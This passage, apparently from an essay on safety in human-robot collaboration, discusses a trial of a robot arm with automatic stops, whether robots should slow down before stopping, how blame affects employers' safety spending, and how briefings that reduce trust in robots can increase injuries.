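The researchers concluded that the arrangement was safe, but in those six runs people were safe because the robot stopped. Four of the 16 people needed the automatic stop at least once in about three minutes of work. The test conditions also favoured safety. The arm moved at only 0.25 metres per second on average, and an observer held an emergency stop button. People also lost points for entering the orange and red zones, whereas workers are more likely to lose money for being slow.

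The time saved may not be large, either. If the arm had run at half speed whenever someone was in the orange zone, it would have lost about six seconds per run, or a tenth of the task time. This is a rough estimate, because the trial had no comparison group working with a robot that slowed down, and people might have moved differently around one.

Both sides want the robot to stop before it hits anyone, but they disagree about whether it should slow down first. A robot can slow down and also keep the worker informed. Pereira and colleagues suggest adding lights or a display to show when their robot is slowing for someone. One of their participants already planned around the arm by taking pieces from the side it was moving away from. Good information makes this kind of planning easier, and automatic braking protects people who misjudge the arm's movement.

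Who is held responsible for an injury also affects how much an employer does to prevent it. If the employer can blame a worker who ignored an orange warning, it has less reason to buy better sensors or allow more time for the job.

### When people trust the robot too little

Remedies that reduce trust can go too far. Suppose that lifting a part with a robot injures someone once in 100,000 lifts, while lifting it by hand injures someone once in 20,000. A frightening safety briefing halves the robot's injury rate by making people more careful, but it also leads some workers to lift by hand instead. If they do this for more than about 11% of all lifts, the briefing causes more injuries than it prevents.

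The same problem arises in an evacuation. A robot that discourages people from following it may save them from a blocked exit, but it may also send them back towards the fire when its directions were right. Researchers would have to test such a robot both when it is right and when it is wrong, and count how many people follow it each time. Having fewer people follow the robot is an improvement only if the drop occurs mostly when it is wrong.
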